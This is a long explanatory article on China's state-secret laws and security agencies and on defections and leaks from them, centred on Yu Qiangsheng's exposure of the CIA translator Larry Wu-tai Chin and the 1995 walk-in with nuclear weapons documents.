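# Defections and document leaks from the People's Republic of China's security apparatus

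## How China protects state secrets and how they get out

The People's Republic of China treats a wide range of official business as state secrets, from weapons programmes to economic planning, and punishes people who pass them abroad, with death in the gravest cases. Even so, since the 1980s intelligence officers have defected, a police chief has sought refuge in an American consulate, and foreign newspapers and scholars have published police files on the mass detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the north-western region of Xinjiang. A defector is an official who leaves for another state and tells it what they know. A document leak is a set of internal files that reaches outsiders without permission, whether an insider took the files or an intruder copied them.

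### The bodies that hold the secrets

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. The government founded it in 1983, largely from the counter-intelligence branch of the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police ministry, and the Communist Party's foreign intelligence department. The MSS works both at home and overseas, so people liken it to the CIA and the FBI combined. It is more secretive than either and still had no public website describing its activities when it opened a social media account in 2023, according to CNN's *China spy agency's social media debut calls for 'all members of society'*.

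Provincial departments and city bureaus, rather than the headquarters in Beijing, do most of the organisation's work, including foreign espionage, according to Brazil (2025) in *Book Research News*, a newsletter by a historian of Chinese intelligence. Xu Yanjun, an officer who tried to steal aerospace technology from General Electric, belonged to the state security department of Jiangsu province. The FBI trapped him in Belgium while he was carrying his work phone, from which the Americans learned details about him, his employer and his mission. Brazil also cites an older division of labour in which Shanghai worked on the United States, Zhejiang on northern Europe and Qingdao on Japan and the Koreas, though recent cases suggest that those lines have blurred. Because foreign operations are spread across the provinces, an officer in a provincial capital may know a good deal about them and could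 be the source of a leak.

The MPS runs the ordinary police and much of the surveillance of the population. Its local bureaus keep the files on who has been stopped, watched or detained, which makes them a likely source of leaks about repression. The Party's political and legal affairs commissions sit above both ministries and exist at every level from the centre down to the county. They coordinate the police, state security, prosecutors and courts and pass the Party's policy down to them. An instruction on how to run a detention camp can therefore be issued as a commission paper and never appear as a law. Chen Wenqing, a former head of the MSS, leads the central commission.

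The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has its own intelligence service, which recruits human sources through what Matthew Brazil calls its Joint Intelligence Bureau. The Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, decides what counts as a military secret. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection, which shares its office with the Party's central secrecy commission, regulates civilian secrecy.

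### The three grades, and the looser labels below them

China passed its State Secrets Law in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and February 2024. The latest revision took effect on 1 May 2024. It passed after two readings in the legislature, while most laws take three, according to *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), a client note by the law firm WilmerHale. The English text of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that has a vital bearing on national security and interests and that only a limited number of people may know for a given period. The subjects it lists include defence, diplomacy, the economy, science and technology, and criminal investigation. The Party's secrets also count if they meet the same definition.

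The grades differ by how much harm a leak would do. The remaining columns below come from the Chinese text in *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), in which NPC Observer, a website that follows the Chinese legislature, compares the old law, the draft and the final version.

| Grade | Harm if it leaks | Usual maximum term | Who may assign it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Extremely serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies, and bodies they authorise |
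| Secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | The same, plus bodies of prefecture-level cities and those they authorise |
| Confidential (秘密) | Harm, with no adjective | 10 years | The same as for secret |

Some English translations call the middle grade "highly secret" and the lowest "secret", while others call the middle grade "secret". A Chinese document that a newspaper describes as "secret" could therefore belong to either grade, and the Chinese characters on its stamp show which.

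An office that carries out or handles a matter another office has already classified must keep the original grade. Officials call this derivative classification, and it explains how a low-level office can properly hold a highly classified document. Beijing has also tried to limit over-classification. The 2024 law requires an annual review of secrets. The secrecy administration's (国家保密局) 2025 classification rules, *国家秘密定密管理规定*, direct offices to keep the number of secrets to a minimum and to mark them precisely.

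Many sensitive documents have no secrecy grade. "Internal" (内部, *neibu*) is an old handling label, separate from the three legal grades, for material that should stay inside the Party, the state or a single workplace. The 2024 law refers instead to "work secrets", matters that are not state secrets but whose release would have "certain adverse effects". The draft of October 2023 more specifically covered leaks that would hinder an office's normal functions or harm national security or the public interest, but legislators dropped that wording and left the details to separate rules. In *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, Geotechnopolit considers the foreign alarm about this overdone, because the Civil Servant Law of 2005 already required officials to keep work secrets and the United States has a similar category, "controlled unclassified information".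 That is a fair point about how new the category is, but officials must still guess whether they can safely show a routine budget table to a friend, and Geotechnopolit concedes that the term created a more ambiguous area.

The Counter-Espionage Law, which the legislature revised in 2023, covers even more material. Espionage used to mean obtaining or passing on state secrets and intelligence. Article 4 now adds other documents, data, materials and items "related to national security and interests", a phrase the law does not define. A person can therefore go to prison for handing over a file that has no secrecy stamp.

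### Everyday controls on officials

The State Secrets Law divides people whose jobs involve state secrets into core, important and ordinary classes, according to how much secret material they handle. They undergo vetting, sign a secrecy pledge and need approval for every trip abroad. When they leave the job, they enter a cooling-off period whose length usually depends on the grade of the material and the nature of the work. The 2010 law restricted which jobs they could take during this period, and the 2024 revision also restricted them from leaving the country. Their duty to keep the secrets continues indefinitely after the period ends.

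Travel controls reach well beyond this group. Capital FM's *China tightens travel restrictions for citizens*, a BBC report, quotes a retired low-ranking civil servant in Anhui province whose workplace collected its employees' passports around 2018. It still has his, a year after he retired. Staff had to give reasons for a trip, and visits to relatives were more likely to be approved than holidays. He thought the main purpose was to stop corrupt officials from fleeing with their money, and that protecting secrets might also be a reason in the case of senior people. An employee of a state-owned financial institution in Beijing described the same system, with Japan "definitely off-limits". Under rules announced in 2026, the authorities can also bar citizens from leaving for up to three years if they judge that those citizens harmed national security while overseas. People often learn of an exit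 ban only when they apply for papers or try to leave. A government "rumour-refuting" platform replied that the rules do not restrict the travel of ordinary citizens.

Article 31 of the State Secrets Law also requires offices to set up their own monitoring of information systems and devices, and forbids anyone to connect a classified system to the internet without approved protection. Secrecy inspectors can question staff, read files and take custody of equipment. Article 25 of the Counter-Espionage Law lets state security officers inspect the electronic devices of individuals and organisations with approval from a superior at city level or above. The Henan provincial government's (河南省人民政府) *河南省保守国家秘密管理办法* (2025), in force since February 2026, requires even townships, the lowest level of government, to name someone for daily secrecy work and makes secrecy part of annual appraisals.

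The MSS also takes tips from the public through a telephone hotline, 12339. By the ministry's own count, it has rewarded more than 800 people since 2019, according to *More than 800 people honored for reporting activities endangering national security* in the Party-run Global Times. They include fishermen who pulled surveillance devices out of the sea and a student who reported the sale of state secrets. The Albany Herald's *World in Brief* (2022) reported that rules from 2022 set four levels of cash reward, from less than 10,000 yuan to more than 100,000 (about $15,000), and require the tip to be new to the authorities. For a country of 1.4 billion people, 800 rewards is not many. The hotline may matter more as a deterrent, because a would-be leaker has to worry that any colleague or driver could report them.

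Officials also have an incentive to report themselves. In a case the MSS released in June 2026, a defence researcher had let slip internal information to a supposed consulting firm while he was a postdoctoral fellow abroad. He grew suspicious after counter-espionage training at his new workplace in China and admitted what he had done during a routine one-to-one talk. Global Times reported that the MSS found the "consultants" were foreign intelligence officers and did not prosecute him. The ministry chooses such stories for their moral, and outsiders cannot verify them.

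Articles 110, 111 and 113 of the Criminal Law allow the death penalty for espionage and for supplying secrets or intelligence to foreign bodies, if the harm is particularly grave. Defection alone carries at most ten years under Article 109. Courts do impose the death penalty. In November 2026, a social media account of the secrecy administration announced a death sentence for a central official surnamed Ma, who had allegedly sent a foreign service more than 100 reports for over 1 million yuan. Reuters could not verify the account, and most published cases end in prison, according to CNA's *Chinese official sentenced to death for leaking secrets to foreign country*. The authorities classified 35 items in those reports as state secrets only afterwards, and much of the rest was presumably ungraded.

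### The routes out, and what each kind of evidence proves

Chinese officials acknowledge that the controls sometimes fail. In *保守国家秘密，没有“局外人”*, an article from the secrecy administration's media outlet, Ren Kai (任凯, 2026) complains that staff keep breaking the rules despite repeated bans, that careless leaks recur, and that a few people seek out foreign intelligence services for private gain.

Defectors mostly bring out what they remember. They can explain who reports to whom, which operations succeeded and which colleagues would spy for money. But they know only what happened before they left, and they have reasons to exaggerate, including asylum, money and a book contract. The receiving government rarely publishes their debriefings, so the public usually hears about them from anonymous officials. Defectors' claims are most credible when they lead to something others can check, such as a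 spy's arrest and open trial.

An agent in place keeps his job while secretly reporting to a foreign service. He is worth more to that service than a defector because he can keep answering new questions. Outsiders can learn almost nothing about him until his own side catches him, and then the prosecuting state chooses what to reveal. A published conviction therefore proves that a court punished someone but very little about what he gave away.

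Some of these people are walk-ins, who approach a foreign service unasked and offer secrets. The CIA now advertises for them in Chinese. AFP's *Beijing vows 'measures' after CIA Chinese-language recruitment ad* (2026) describes the agency's February 2026 video, in which a fictional officer types a message on a laptop in his parked car. The video directs viewers to a contact page on Tor, a network that hides who is connecting to whom. Open invitations also attract plants, false volunteers whom a service sends to mislead or test its opponent. The service may give a plant real secrets to make him credible, so the recipient has to judge whether a document is genuine separately from whether the person who delivered it can be trusted.

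Files copied by an insider don't depend on anyone's memory. Outsiders can attempt authentication, which means checking whether a leaked document or a defector's claim is real. They compare the format with known papers, examine the hidden data in the files, look for the named people and ask relatives. The secrecy grade stamped on a document can also help. A "top secret" order that a county office appears to have issued by itself should raise doubts, unless it derives from a higher body's secret. This test is weaker for police and state security papers because the law lets those two services set grades under their own rules. Even an authentic order shows only what an office wanted, not whether subordinates obeyed. Records made during the work, such as registers and photographs, are better evidence of that. The leaker's choice of files can also mislead, and because he needs anonymity, outsiders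 usually can't learn how he got them.

An outside hacker often takes everything within reach, which reduces selection bias. But what he can reach depends on what is online, and Chinese rules bar classified systems from the internet, so he is more likely to get personnel lists, internal memos and photographs than top secret plans. He could also add a forgery to thousands of real files, so verifying a sample does not prove that every page is authentic.

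Secrets are easier to get from contractors than from ministries. Firms that do certain classified work, such as weapons research or building secret computer systems, must by law hold a secrecy licence, but their files can still get out through sales staff, unhappy employees or unsecured servers. The files can show what a company offered, to which office and at what price, although a brochure does not prove that the product worked or that the police bought it.

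Beijing's reaction to a leak is imperfect evidence of whether the material is authentic. A prosecution is stronger evidence than a denial, which Beijing can easily issue even when the material is real. Investigators who need to know whether a leaked item is a state secret must ask the national or provincial secrecy administration for a ruling. If it rules that the item is a state secret, the state has in effect confirmed that the item is real, though usually behind closed doors.

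### Five lessons from the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union also confined its officials, rewarded informers and shot spies, and much of what outsiders believe about how closed states lose secrets comes from its history. Five claims from that history, the Soviet lessons, are worth testing against the Chinese cases:

1. A few well-placed insiders do most of the damage.
2. Intelligence officers leak more often than scientists.
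3. Outsiders learn years late.
4. A foreign service loses its sources when the other side has penetrated that service itself.
5. Strict secrecy slows the leak but does not stop it.

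## Yu Qiangsheng and the exposure of Larry Wu-tai Chin, 1980 to 1986

Yu Qiangsheng (俞强声) was a Chinese counter-intelligence officer who spied for the CIA in Beijing for about five years in the early 1980s and then fled to the United States. His information led the FBI to Larry Wu-tai Chin, a CIA translator who had secretly worked for Beijing since at least 1952. The evidence about Chin is fairly good because he confessed to FBI agents and again in open court. The evidence about Yu is much weaker, since neither government has published a file on him and much of what outsiders know comes from I.C. Smith, a retired FBI agent, and from writers who relied on Smith or on unnamed officials. According to *I.C. Smith*, an interview by PBS's Frontline, Smith became supervisor of the FBI's Chinese intelligence squad in 1979 and worked closely on the Chin case. He was therefore better placed to know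 what the Americans did than what happened inside the Chinese ministries.

### From the police to the CIA

Yu came from an elite Communist family. His father, Huang Jing, had once been married to Jiang Qing, who later married Mao Zedong. His mother, Fan Jin, headed the Beijing Daily and became a vice mayor of Beijing. Biographers say that the dying Huang asked Kang Sheng, the Party's spymaster, to adopt the eighteen-year-old Yu, and that Yu owed much of his career to this. He studied at the University of International Relations, which Chinese intelligence ran, and joined the Beijing police in the mid-1960s. After a period in the countryside, where the Party sent many officials during the Cultural Revolution, he led a task force against supposed counter-revolutionaries. In 1974 he moved to the counter-intelligence branch of the MPS's foreign affairs bureau, and he transferred to the MSS soon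 after its founding in 1983.

The French journalist Roger Faligot, in his history *Chinese Spies*, traces Yu's contact with the CIA back to Chin himself. In 1980 Chin told his handlers that a new CIA officer was coming to work undercover at the American embassy in Beijing, and Yu's superiors sent him to recruit the newcomer. This gave Yu an approved reason to meet a CIA officer, which very few Chinese officials had. He used it to offer his own services and became an agent in place. The story has clearly been retold several times, since some versions make Yu a department chief in the MSS at the time of the approach, three years before the ministry existed. In 1980 he would have been an MPS officer.

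People who wrote about Yu disagree about why he spied for the CIA. One explanation is revenge. Red Guards, the radical youth groups of the Cultural Revolution, publicly degraded his mother, and Yu, a policeman who could not protect her, grew increasingly resentful. Smith, who met Yu after the operation was over, put more weight on disillusionment. He thought the "golden youth" of the elite could see the system's hypocrisy better than anyone, and that Yu decided to hit back. But he also thought Yu enjoyed the danger, and said Yu "would have paid the CIA to allow him to be their spy". Yu could have had all of these motives.

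Smith also said that Yu strolled around headquarters photographing papers on other people's desks, pulled files, asked questions and searched his supervisor's desk, where he found some of the most secret information in the building. Colleagues indulged him because of his parents. If this account is accurate, Yu's family connections let him get around rules that would have stopped an ordinary officer. China would not pass its State Secrets Law for some years.

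### The clues to a spy in American intelligence

According to a 2015 Voice of America report, Yu told the CIA in early 1982 that a Chinese spy would land in Beijing on a Pan Am flight on 6 February and stay in room 553 of the Qianmen Hotel. From there he would telephone Zhu Entao, deputy director of the MPS's foreign affairs bureau. The ministry would give the spy deputy bureau-level rank, and he would fly home on 27 February. Yu apparently did not supply a name, but the flight details gave investigators a passenger list to check.

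The first warning that reached the FBI was much vaguer. Smith recalled that in September 1982 the CIA reported only that a long-standing Chinese mole had penetrated American intelligence, without giving the person's sex or ethnicity. Smith gave the unknown source the codename PLANESMAN, after the sailor who controls a submarine's depth. Nspirement, a website that draws on Tod Hoffman's 2008 book *The Spy Within*, dates the warning to October. If Yu had already described the flight and the hotel room by February, the CIA waited seven months before telling the FBI and then left out the most useful details. But Yu may have supplied some of those details later than the published accounts suggest.

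The FBI began investigating Chin in December 1983, according to a source quoted in the Washington Post article *Chin Believed Planted in U.S. as Spy* (Marcus and Pichirallo, 1985). The bureau had therefore taken more than a year after the warning to identify a suspect. It had been investigating Chin for about two years by the time Yu was debriefed in America, which contradicts the common account that Yu first named him there.

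Evidence from the criminal case fits Yu's lead well. An FBI affidavit stated that Chinese intelligence had honoured Chin with the title of "deputy bureau chief". An FBI agent testified that Chin was guest of honour at a 1982 banquet in Beijing attended by the head of the Chinese intelligence service and his retired predecessor. Chin also kept meticulous diaries. Murphy (1986) reported in *Chin*, for the same newspaper, that he even listed in them dishes, including "bears' feet", that he had eaten in Beijing with three senior intelligence officials. Few defectors' claims can be checked this well, since Yu had no hand in what Chin wrote in his diary. The evidence for the hotel room and the flight is weaker, because these details became widely known some thirty years after the trial, when anyone retelling Yu's tip could already have known about Chin's journey.

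### What a translator could see

Chin, whose name in Mandarin is Jin Wudai (金无怠), came from Beijing. He started working for the US Army's liaison office in China in 1943, interpreted at the American consulate in Shanghai in 1948 and joined the CIA in 1952. He spent most of his career at the agency's Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which translated foreign broadcasts and publicly available newspapers such as the People's Daily. According to a later ProPublica article by a reporter who had covered the trial, CIA officials decided that translators would understand a state-controlled press better if they could also read the agency's secret reports.

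That decision gave Chin access to far more than newspapers. The officials who spoke to Marcus and Pichirallo called him a "document control officer" who routed finished intelligence reports through the CIA and on to the White House and other departments. He held a codeword clearance, which gives access to especially restricted material. *Bigger Role Laid to Suspected Spy* (Wines, 1985) quoted senior officials who believed he had seen virtually every top-secret American report on Asia for at least two decades. Other current and former officials played down his role and doubted that he had access to extremely sensitive papers.

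Cy Braegelmann, Chin's former boss, told the jury that his Chinese section handled an average of 50 classified documents a day, which comes to roughly 12,000 in a working year. Guards checked people leaving the building only "once in a while". When a lawyer asked whether they ever frisked employees, Braegelmann answered "Oh no, no" (Murphy, 1986, *Top CIA Official Gives Chin Jurors a Lesson in Intelligence Gathering*).

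*Chin's Motives Debated at Spy Trial's Opening* (Murphy, 1986) reports FBI agents' testimony about the method Chin described to them. He chose the documents himself, carried them out of the office in his briefcase or coat pocket, photographed them at home and gave the undeveloped film to a contact at a shopping mall in Toronto. Each delivery was so large that two translators in China needed two months to translate it. The CIA gave him only one polygraph test in nearly thirty years, and he said he passed because the questions were vague and not in Chinese.

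The prosecutors could not show the jury the papers Chin had passed. They offered similar documents that he could have seen at work, and the CIA witnesses conceded that they had never seen the stolen ones. Most estimates of the damage therefore start from what he had access to and assume that he handed over a great deal of it. One official told Wines: "He photographed it and he gave it to them." That official and others were speaking within days of the arrest, while the damage assessment was still under way. They thought Chin had probably given Beijing an inside view of American policy during the Vietnam War, and they suspected that he was the reason American espionage in China had done so badly for some 20 years. Another official was less alarmed and said Chin "wasn't a Walker", referring to John Walker, an American who had run a spy ring for the Soviet Union, but granted that Beijing had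 thought Chin's information worth a decoration.

There is stronger evidence that Chin passed on information about prisoners of war. According to the FBI affidavit, Chinese intelligence paid him $2,000 in 1952 for telling it where Chinese prisoners were held in Korea and what American and Korean interrogators wanted to learn from them. According to ProPublica, he also deliberately mistranslated the prisoners' answers.

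The most famous claim about Chin is that he warned Mao of President Nixon's plan to make peace with China, which let Mao drive a harder bargain. The public evidence doesn't show what Mao learned from Chin or whether it changed anything. Chin's lawyer told the jury that his client had informed Beijing of Washington's intentions at a critical moment, but the defence had every reason to exaggerate the episode because it presented his spying as a contribution to peace. Chin told the FBI that he had no contact with his handler, Ou Qiming, from 1967 to 1976, because Ou was in a Chinese prison. Those years cover all of Nixon's secret diplomacy. According to other testimony, Chin met Chinese agents regularly from 1970, so he could have used another channel. The CIA's deputy director for operations, John Stein, testified that even he had not known in 1969 what Nixon was planning, though Chin might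 have picked up hints in the reports he saw as a translator.

### Thirty-three years, or more than forty

Accounts of how long Chin spied vary by decades, mostly because their starting points differ. *Decade of the Spy*, a chapter in a US government reader on counter-intelligence, puts his spying at 33 years.

| Start | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1940s | More than 40 years | Investigators' belief that Chinese Communist intelligence trained him as a student, reported by Marcus and Pichirallo |
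| 1949 | 36 years | Chin's own statement to the FBI, reported by Murphy |
| 1952 | 33 years | The count in *Decade of the Spy*; also the year of the first payment in the FBI affidavit |
| Not specified | 11 years | What Chin admitted at his trial, according to *Decade of the Spy* |

The figure of more than 40 years is the length of Chin's service with the American government, including his later consulting. The affidavit has less detail on the early period, but it describes a "Dr. Wang" who taught him the aims of the Communist Party in 1943 and 1944 and introduced him to a "Mr. Wang of the Shanghai Police" in 1948. This could have been grooming for espionage, and Brazil describes Chin as a mole whom Chinese intelligence planted before the Communist victory of 1949. But 1952 is the first year with a specific act of espionage and a payment, so 33 years is the safest figure for the length of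 his spying.

The amount Chin received is also uncertain. He told the FBI it was about $140,000, prosecutors put the total at $180,000 or more, and one of the anonymous sources spoke of over $1 million. Chin loved blackjack and owned a large amount of rental property. Some investigators thought he gambled partly to explain why a CIA translator had so much cash.

Chin kept taking Beijing's money after he retired in January 1981 and lost his daily supply of documents. He told his handlers that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, had hired him. He then translated parts of *The Puzzle Palace*, James Bamford's bestselling book about the NSA, and passed the translation off as a secret report. By his account, his handlers were pleased. They had run him for three decades and had even less reason to doubt him than the CIA did, and apparently nobody in Beijing compared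 the report with the book.

### The arrest and the trial

Three FBI agents went to Chin's apartment in Alexandria, Virginia, on 22 November 1985 and talked to him for six hours. They knew so much about his trips to Hong Kong and Beijing that he was "literally stunned", one of them testified. Chin guessed that Ou Qiming had defected and told the FBI everything. He also offered to become a double agent, according to a court document mentioned in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). The agents arrested him that night.

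Chin's wrong guess about Ou was useful to the Americans. The FBI refused to name its original source, and prosecutors tried to stop the defence from asking about it. After a long discussion, the judge let the defence ask only whether the FBI agent had checked with Ou about the stolen documents. The agent answered "No". Press reports of the trial did not name Yu, and officials said they did not know where Ou was.

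The trial opened on 4 February 1986. Chin confessed on the stand, but claimed that he had passed only information that would calm Chinese suspicions of the United States and help Premier Zhou Enlai's faction against Mao's. The prosecutor replied that Chin had done it for money. On 1 July 1981 Chin had received a medal at CIA headquarters for three decades of service, and two weeks later a senior Chinese intelligence official in Hong Kong paid him $40,000. The jury convicted him in less than four hours on all 17 counts, including espionage, conspiracy and tax offences. The Washington Post dated the verdict to 7 February and *Decade of the Spy* to 8 February. The judge's reference to a four-day trial supports the earlier date. The Los Angeles Times article *Convicted Spy Chin Apparent Suicide Victim* (1986) called Chin the first American ever convicted of spying for China.

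Chin faced two life terms plus 83 years. In jail he told reporters that his imprisonment was a small price for friendship between the two countries and that he had "nothing to regret". His children took a similar view, and his daughter called him a misunderstood goodwill ambassador (Murphy, 1986, *To Family, Chin's Conviction 'a Horrible Error'*). When the reporters asked whether he would accept asylum in China, Chin said he would have to think it over. In a television interview the following week, shortly before his death, he said he would go if he could. Beijing did nothing to get him back. Brazil counts him among several people whom China left in foreign custody because it rejects spy trades, which would mean admitting that it spies.

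Chin died in his cell on 21 February 1986, before sentencing. *Spy Larry Chin Dies in Apparent Suicide* (Murphy 1986) reported that the authorities believed he had killed himself, and medical examiners later confirmed it. According to *Decade of the Spy*, he had agreed a few days before his death to tell the CIA about his spying in exchange for immunity from further prosecution. When he died, the agency lost its best chance of learning what Beijing had received. Chin's lawyers asked the court to set aside the conviction because he had died before he could appeal. The trial judge refused in *United States v. Chin* (Merhige 1986), citing a letter in which Chin had told his wife that he would not appeal and noting that he had "fully corroborated the Government's case" on the stand.

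### The French diplomat

The *Historical Dictionary of Chinese Intelligence*, by Smith and Nigel West, also credits Yu with exposing Bernard Boursicot, a junior French diplomat whose affair with the opera singer Shi Pei Pu inspired the play *M. Butterfly*. Boursicot began the affair in Beijing in the 1960s, believing Shi was a woman, and later passed embassy documents to Chinese intelligence so that he could keep seeing Shi. French counter-intelligence arrested both in 1983, and a Paris court sentenced each to six years in prison in 1986.

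Yu's part in exposing Boursicot is much harder to confirm than his part in the Chin case. The French made their arrests about two years before Yu fled, so he could only have exposed Boursicot as an agent in place, with the CIA passing his tip to Paris. That's possible, but a simpler explanation is that the French could have noticed Boursicot because he was by then living in Paris with a Chinese citizen.

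### When Yu left and what post he held

According to the most detailed account, Yu left in October 1985 through Kai Tak airport in British-ruled Hong Kong. He was supposedly visiting his girlfriend, a Frenchwoman who worked for the US State Department. American intelligence called the operation to get him out JADE POWDER. The Washington Free Beacon also dates his departure to 1985, but *Possible Shake Up in Chinese State Security* (2012), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, and the account based on Hoffman's book date it to 1986.

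The earlier year is more plausible. When the FBI confronted Chin in November 1985, it revealed how much it knew about his meetings in Beijing. If Yu had still been working at the MSS, his colleagues would have started looking for the leak at once, and the CIA would have been risking his life for an arrest. The later date may come from newspapers, because the French news agency AFP broke the story of Yu's escape on 1 September 1986, and American and Hong Kong papers followed.

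Those early reports also confused the defector's name and post. Some newspapers named him as Yu Zhensan and called him head of the MSS's foreign affairs bureau. RANE describes him as director of the North America department, which is now the usual description, and another account says he also briefly ran the Beijing state security bureau. He had worked in the foreign affairs bureau of the MPS, so reporters may have attached his old office to the new ministry. Whichever title is right, he was a senior counter-intelligence officer who knew about operations against the United States.

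### The effect on the young MSS

The MSS was about two years old when Yu left. Historians usually say that his defection led to the removal of Ling Yun, its first minister, and to a reorganisation. Asked about Yu, Ling's successor, Jia Chunwang, said only "It's very regrettable." But Jia became minister in September 1985, a month before Yu most likely escaped. Either Yu left before October, or Ling, who was in his late sixties, was already leaving office.

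The effect on operations abroad seems clearer. Alex Joske's 2022 book *Spies and Lies* describes tighter restrictions on the MSS's work overseas. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, wanted good relations with the West for his economic reforms and was already wary of spy scandals. He had also come to prefer the army's military attachés as the main intelligence officers in Chinese embassies. Yu's escape therefore strengthened a policy Deng already favoured, and people outside the Party cannot tell how much of the caution it caused.

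Yu's younger brother, Yu Zhengsheng, rose to the top of the Party despite the defection. He ran Hubei province and then Shanghai, and later joined the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the Party, and chaired the country's main political advisory body. Outsiders have guessed that he was protected by his father-in-law, Zhang Aiping, who was defence minister at the time, or by his friendship with Deng's eldest son. A relative without such connections might have fared much worse, so his career is poor evidence of how Beijing generally treats defectors' families.

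### What one officer's access was worth

Chin's exposure was the clearest benefit of Yu's spying, but it came late. Chin had retired from the CIA a year before Yu described the February 1982 trip, so most of the secrets had already gone to Beijing. The arrest may still have prevented further leaks, because the agency had kept Chin on as a consultant and, in mid-1985, while the FBI was investigating him, CIA officials asked him to come back full-time. A source familiar with the case called this request an apparent blunder and ruled out a trick to help the investigators. It suggests that the FBI kept its suspicions from much of the CIA, or that the CIA's personnel office was never told.

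Yu's broader knowledge may have mattered more. David Major, a former FBI counter-intelligence official, told a congressional commission in 2016 that Yu was the first person to help American intelligence understand how Chinese intelligence worked. An officer of Yu's rank could describe the people and habits of a whole organisation as it was taking shape. Outsiders cannot check Major's claim because the debriefings are still secret, but it fits the way specialists talk about Yu. When reports appeared in 2012 that the United States had turned another Chinese security official, RANE compared the case with Yu's. Michael Pillsbury, an American China specialist who used information from five Chinese defectors in a book, told the Washington Free Beacon that defectors with access to secrets are rare and that very few have written about what they know or given interviews.

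Yu kept his secret inside the Chinese services for about five years, from his first approach in 1980 until his escape. The public learned of him in September 1986, four years after the CIA warned the FBI and ten months after Chin's arrest. His codename, the details of the hotel and the stories about his mother became public over the following decades, mostly through retired Americans.

Even wilder stories spread about Yu's later life. During the 1990s Chinese state media claimed that five agents had pursued him and that he had drowned off the coast of South America. Another rumour was that someone had fed him radioactive salt. Such stories would have been a useful warning to other officers whether or not anyone in Beijing believed them. Smith dismissed the assassination story in 2015 and recalled pub crawls with Yu in Georgetown, Washington. In his 2025 book *China's Spies*, West reported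 that Yu had worked as a consultant to the intelligence services of the United States and its closest English-speaking allies and had died in 2013. West and Smith wrote a book together, so they are not fully independent sources, but a quiet retirement is easier to believe than the Chinese version. Where he died is not publicly known.

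## Nuclear weapons secrets: the 1995 walk-in and the 2026 accusation against General Zhang Youxia

Yu Qiangsheng, who most likely fled in 1985, was most valuable for what he knew about spies. In 1995, a Chinese missile specialist brought documents from China's strategic weapons programme to the CIA. American agencies argued for years over whether Beijing had sent him, but they came to accept that the documents were accurate. In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials in Beijing had accused China's most senior general, Zhang Youxia, of passing nuclear data to the United States. Beijing has never made the accusation publicly, and outsiders have no documents to check it against.

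### A volunteer with 13,000 pages

China conducted nuclear tests from 1992 to 1996, apparently to develop smaller and lighter warheads. Some American analysts suspected that the designs drew on stolen American secrets. Then a Chinese citizen approached the CIA outside China and offered documents. The best-known account is the Cox Report (1999), by a House committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. According to the committee, one of the papers was an official Chinese document classified "Secret", which could refer to either the middle or the lowest Chinese classification level. It contained design information on the W-88, the most advanced American nuclear warhead, and technical information on five others.

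The CIA had not sought the man out, according to the report's overview, which the Arms Control Association reproduced. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Had Details of U.S. Nuclear Missiles* (1999) reported that he gave American diplomats a chart and drawings, apparently in Taiwan, and offered to spy for the United States. The document on the warheads dated from 1988, seven years earlier.

It was also a small part of what he brought. *China Spy Probe Shifts to Missiles* (Pincus and Loeb, 2000) put the whole collection at 13,000 pages and described the man as a former missile specialist. He had smuggled the papers out of China by DHL courier. CIA linguists translated the title of each major portion, but fully translated only a 76-page section on nuclear warheads, about 0.6 per cent of the total.

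### Had Chinese intelligence sent him?

The CIA decided in 1996 that the walk-in was a double agent working for the MSS, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Cox committee repeated the finding but gave no grounds for it. The only reason officials later disclosed was that he had failed a CIA polygraph, or lie-detector test. That is weak evidence by itself, since Larry Chin said he had passed his polygraph while spying for Beijing.

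People who thought Beijing had sent him also had to explain why it would show Washington that it had stolen American warhead secrets. A 2006 review for lawmakers, the Congressional Research Service's *China*, collected the suggestions:

- Chinese intelligence wanted to build up the man's credibility, presumably so that the Americans would believe him later.
- Beijing wanted its nuclear forces to look more formidable, to discourage the United States from intervening in a regional crisis.
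- It hoped to start a disruptive spy hunt in America.
- It wanted Americans to distrust Chinese students, so that the students would go home.

The review also considered the possibility that Beijing had not planned the disclosure. Someone in China could have made a mistake, the man could have been selling the papers for his own benefit, or a rival of China could have planted them in Taiwan. Cox said the man had also offered material to Taiwan, which would be consistent with looking for a buyer.

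Some in the American government doubted the theory that he was a plant. In 1997 a team under Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, reviewed the small part of the documents that linguists had translated. One participant told Pincus and Loeb that, if the man was a double agent, the team found it "baffling that such valuable information was planted with him". The FBI brought him to the United States, questioned him and concluded that he was genuine. By October 2000 the CIA itself called the evidence about him "inconclusive" but agreed that his information had proved accurate.

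The FBI's view seems more likely. Even if a plant needs some real secrets to be credible, 13,000 pages is a lot to give away. The MSS would also lose control of him once he moved to America, where the FBI could question him for as long as it liked. But the CIA may have had better reasons than the polygraph and kept them secret. According to an encyclopedia article on the *Cox Report*, the academic Hui Zhang wrote in 2025 that the man's intentions had never been explained.

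A spy hunt followed and did a great deal of damage in American laboratories. This doesn't show that Beijing intended it, since the papers would have caused the same alarm coming from an honest defector.

### What the untranslated pages contained

The CIA distrusted the man, so it saw little urgency in translating the rest of his papers. One nuclear weapons official told Pincus and Loeb that the agency's linguists had read them for useful intelligence about Chinese missiles and warheads and decided that they contained none. Nobody checked whether the papers contained stolen American missile secrets. The FBI pushed hard for a full translation in late 1998, but the CIA ordered one only after it had finished assessing the damage in March 1999. It then brought in Chinese-language linguists from across the government.

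The linguists found two kinds of information. A former intelligence official who had reviewed much of the translation said the documents appeared to be a five-year "strategic plan" for China's new generation of missiles. Another expert called the material "an embarrassment of riches", which is hard to reconcile with the CIA's first reading. The officials who described the plan to the newspaper gave no details of the missiles, so the public learned very little about the plan's contents.

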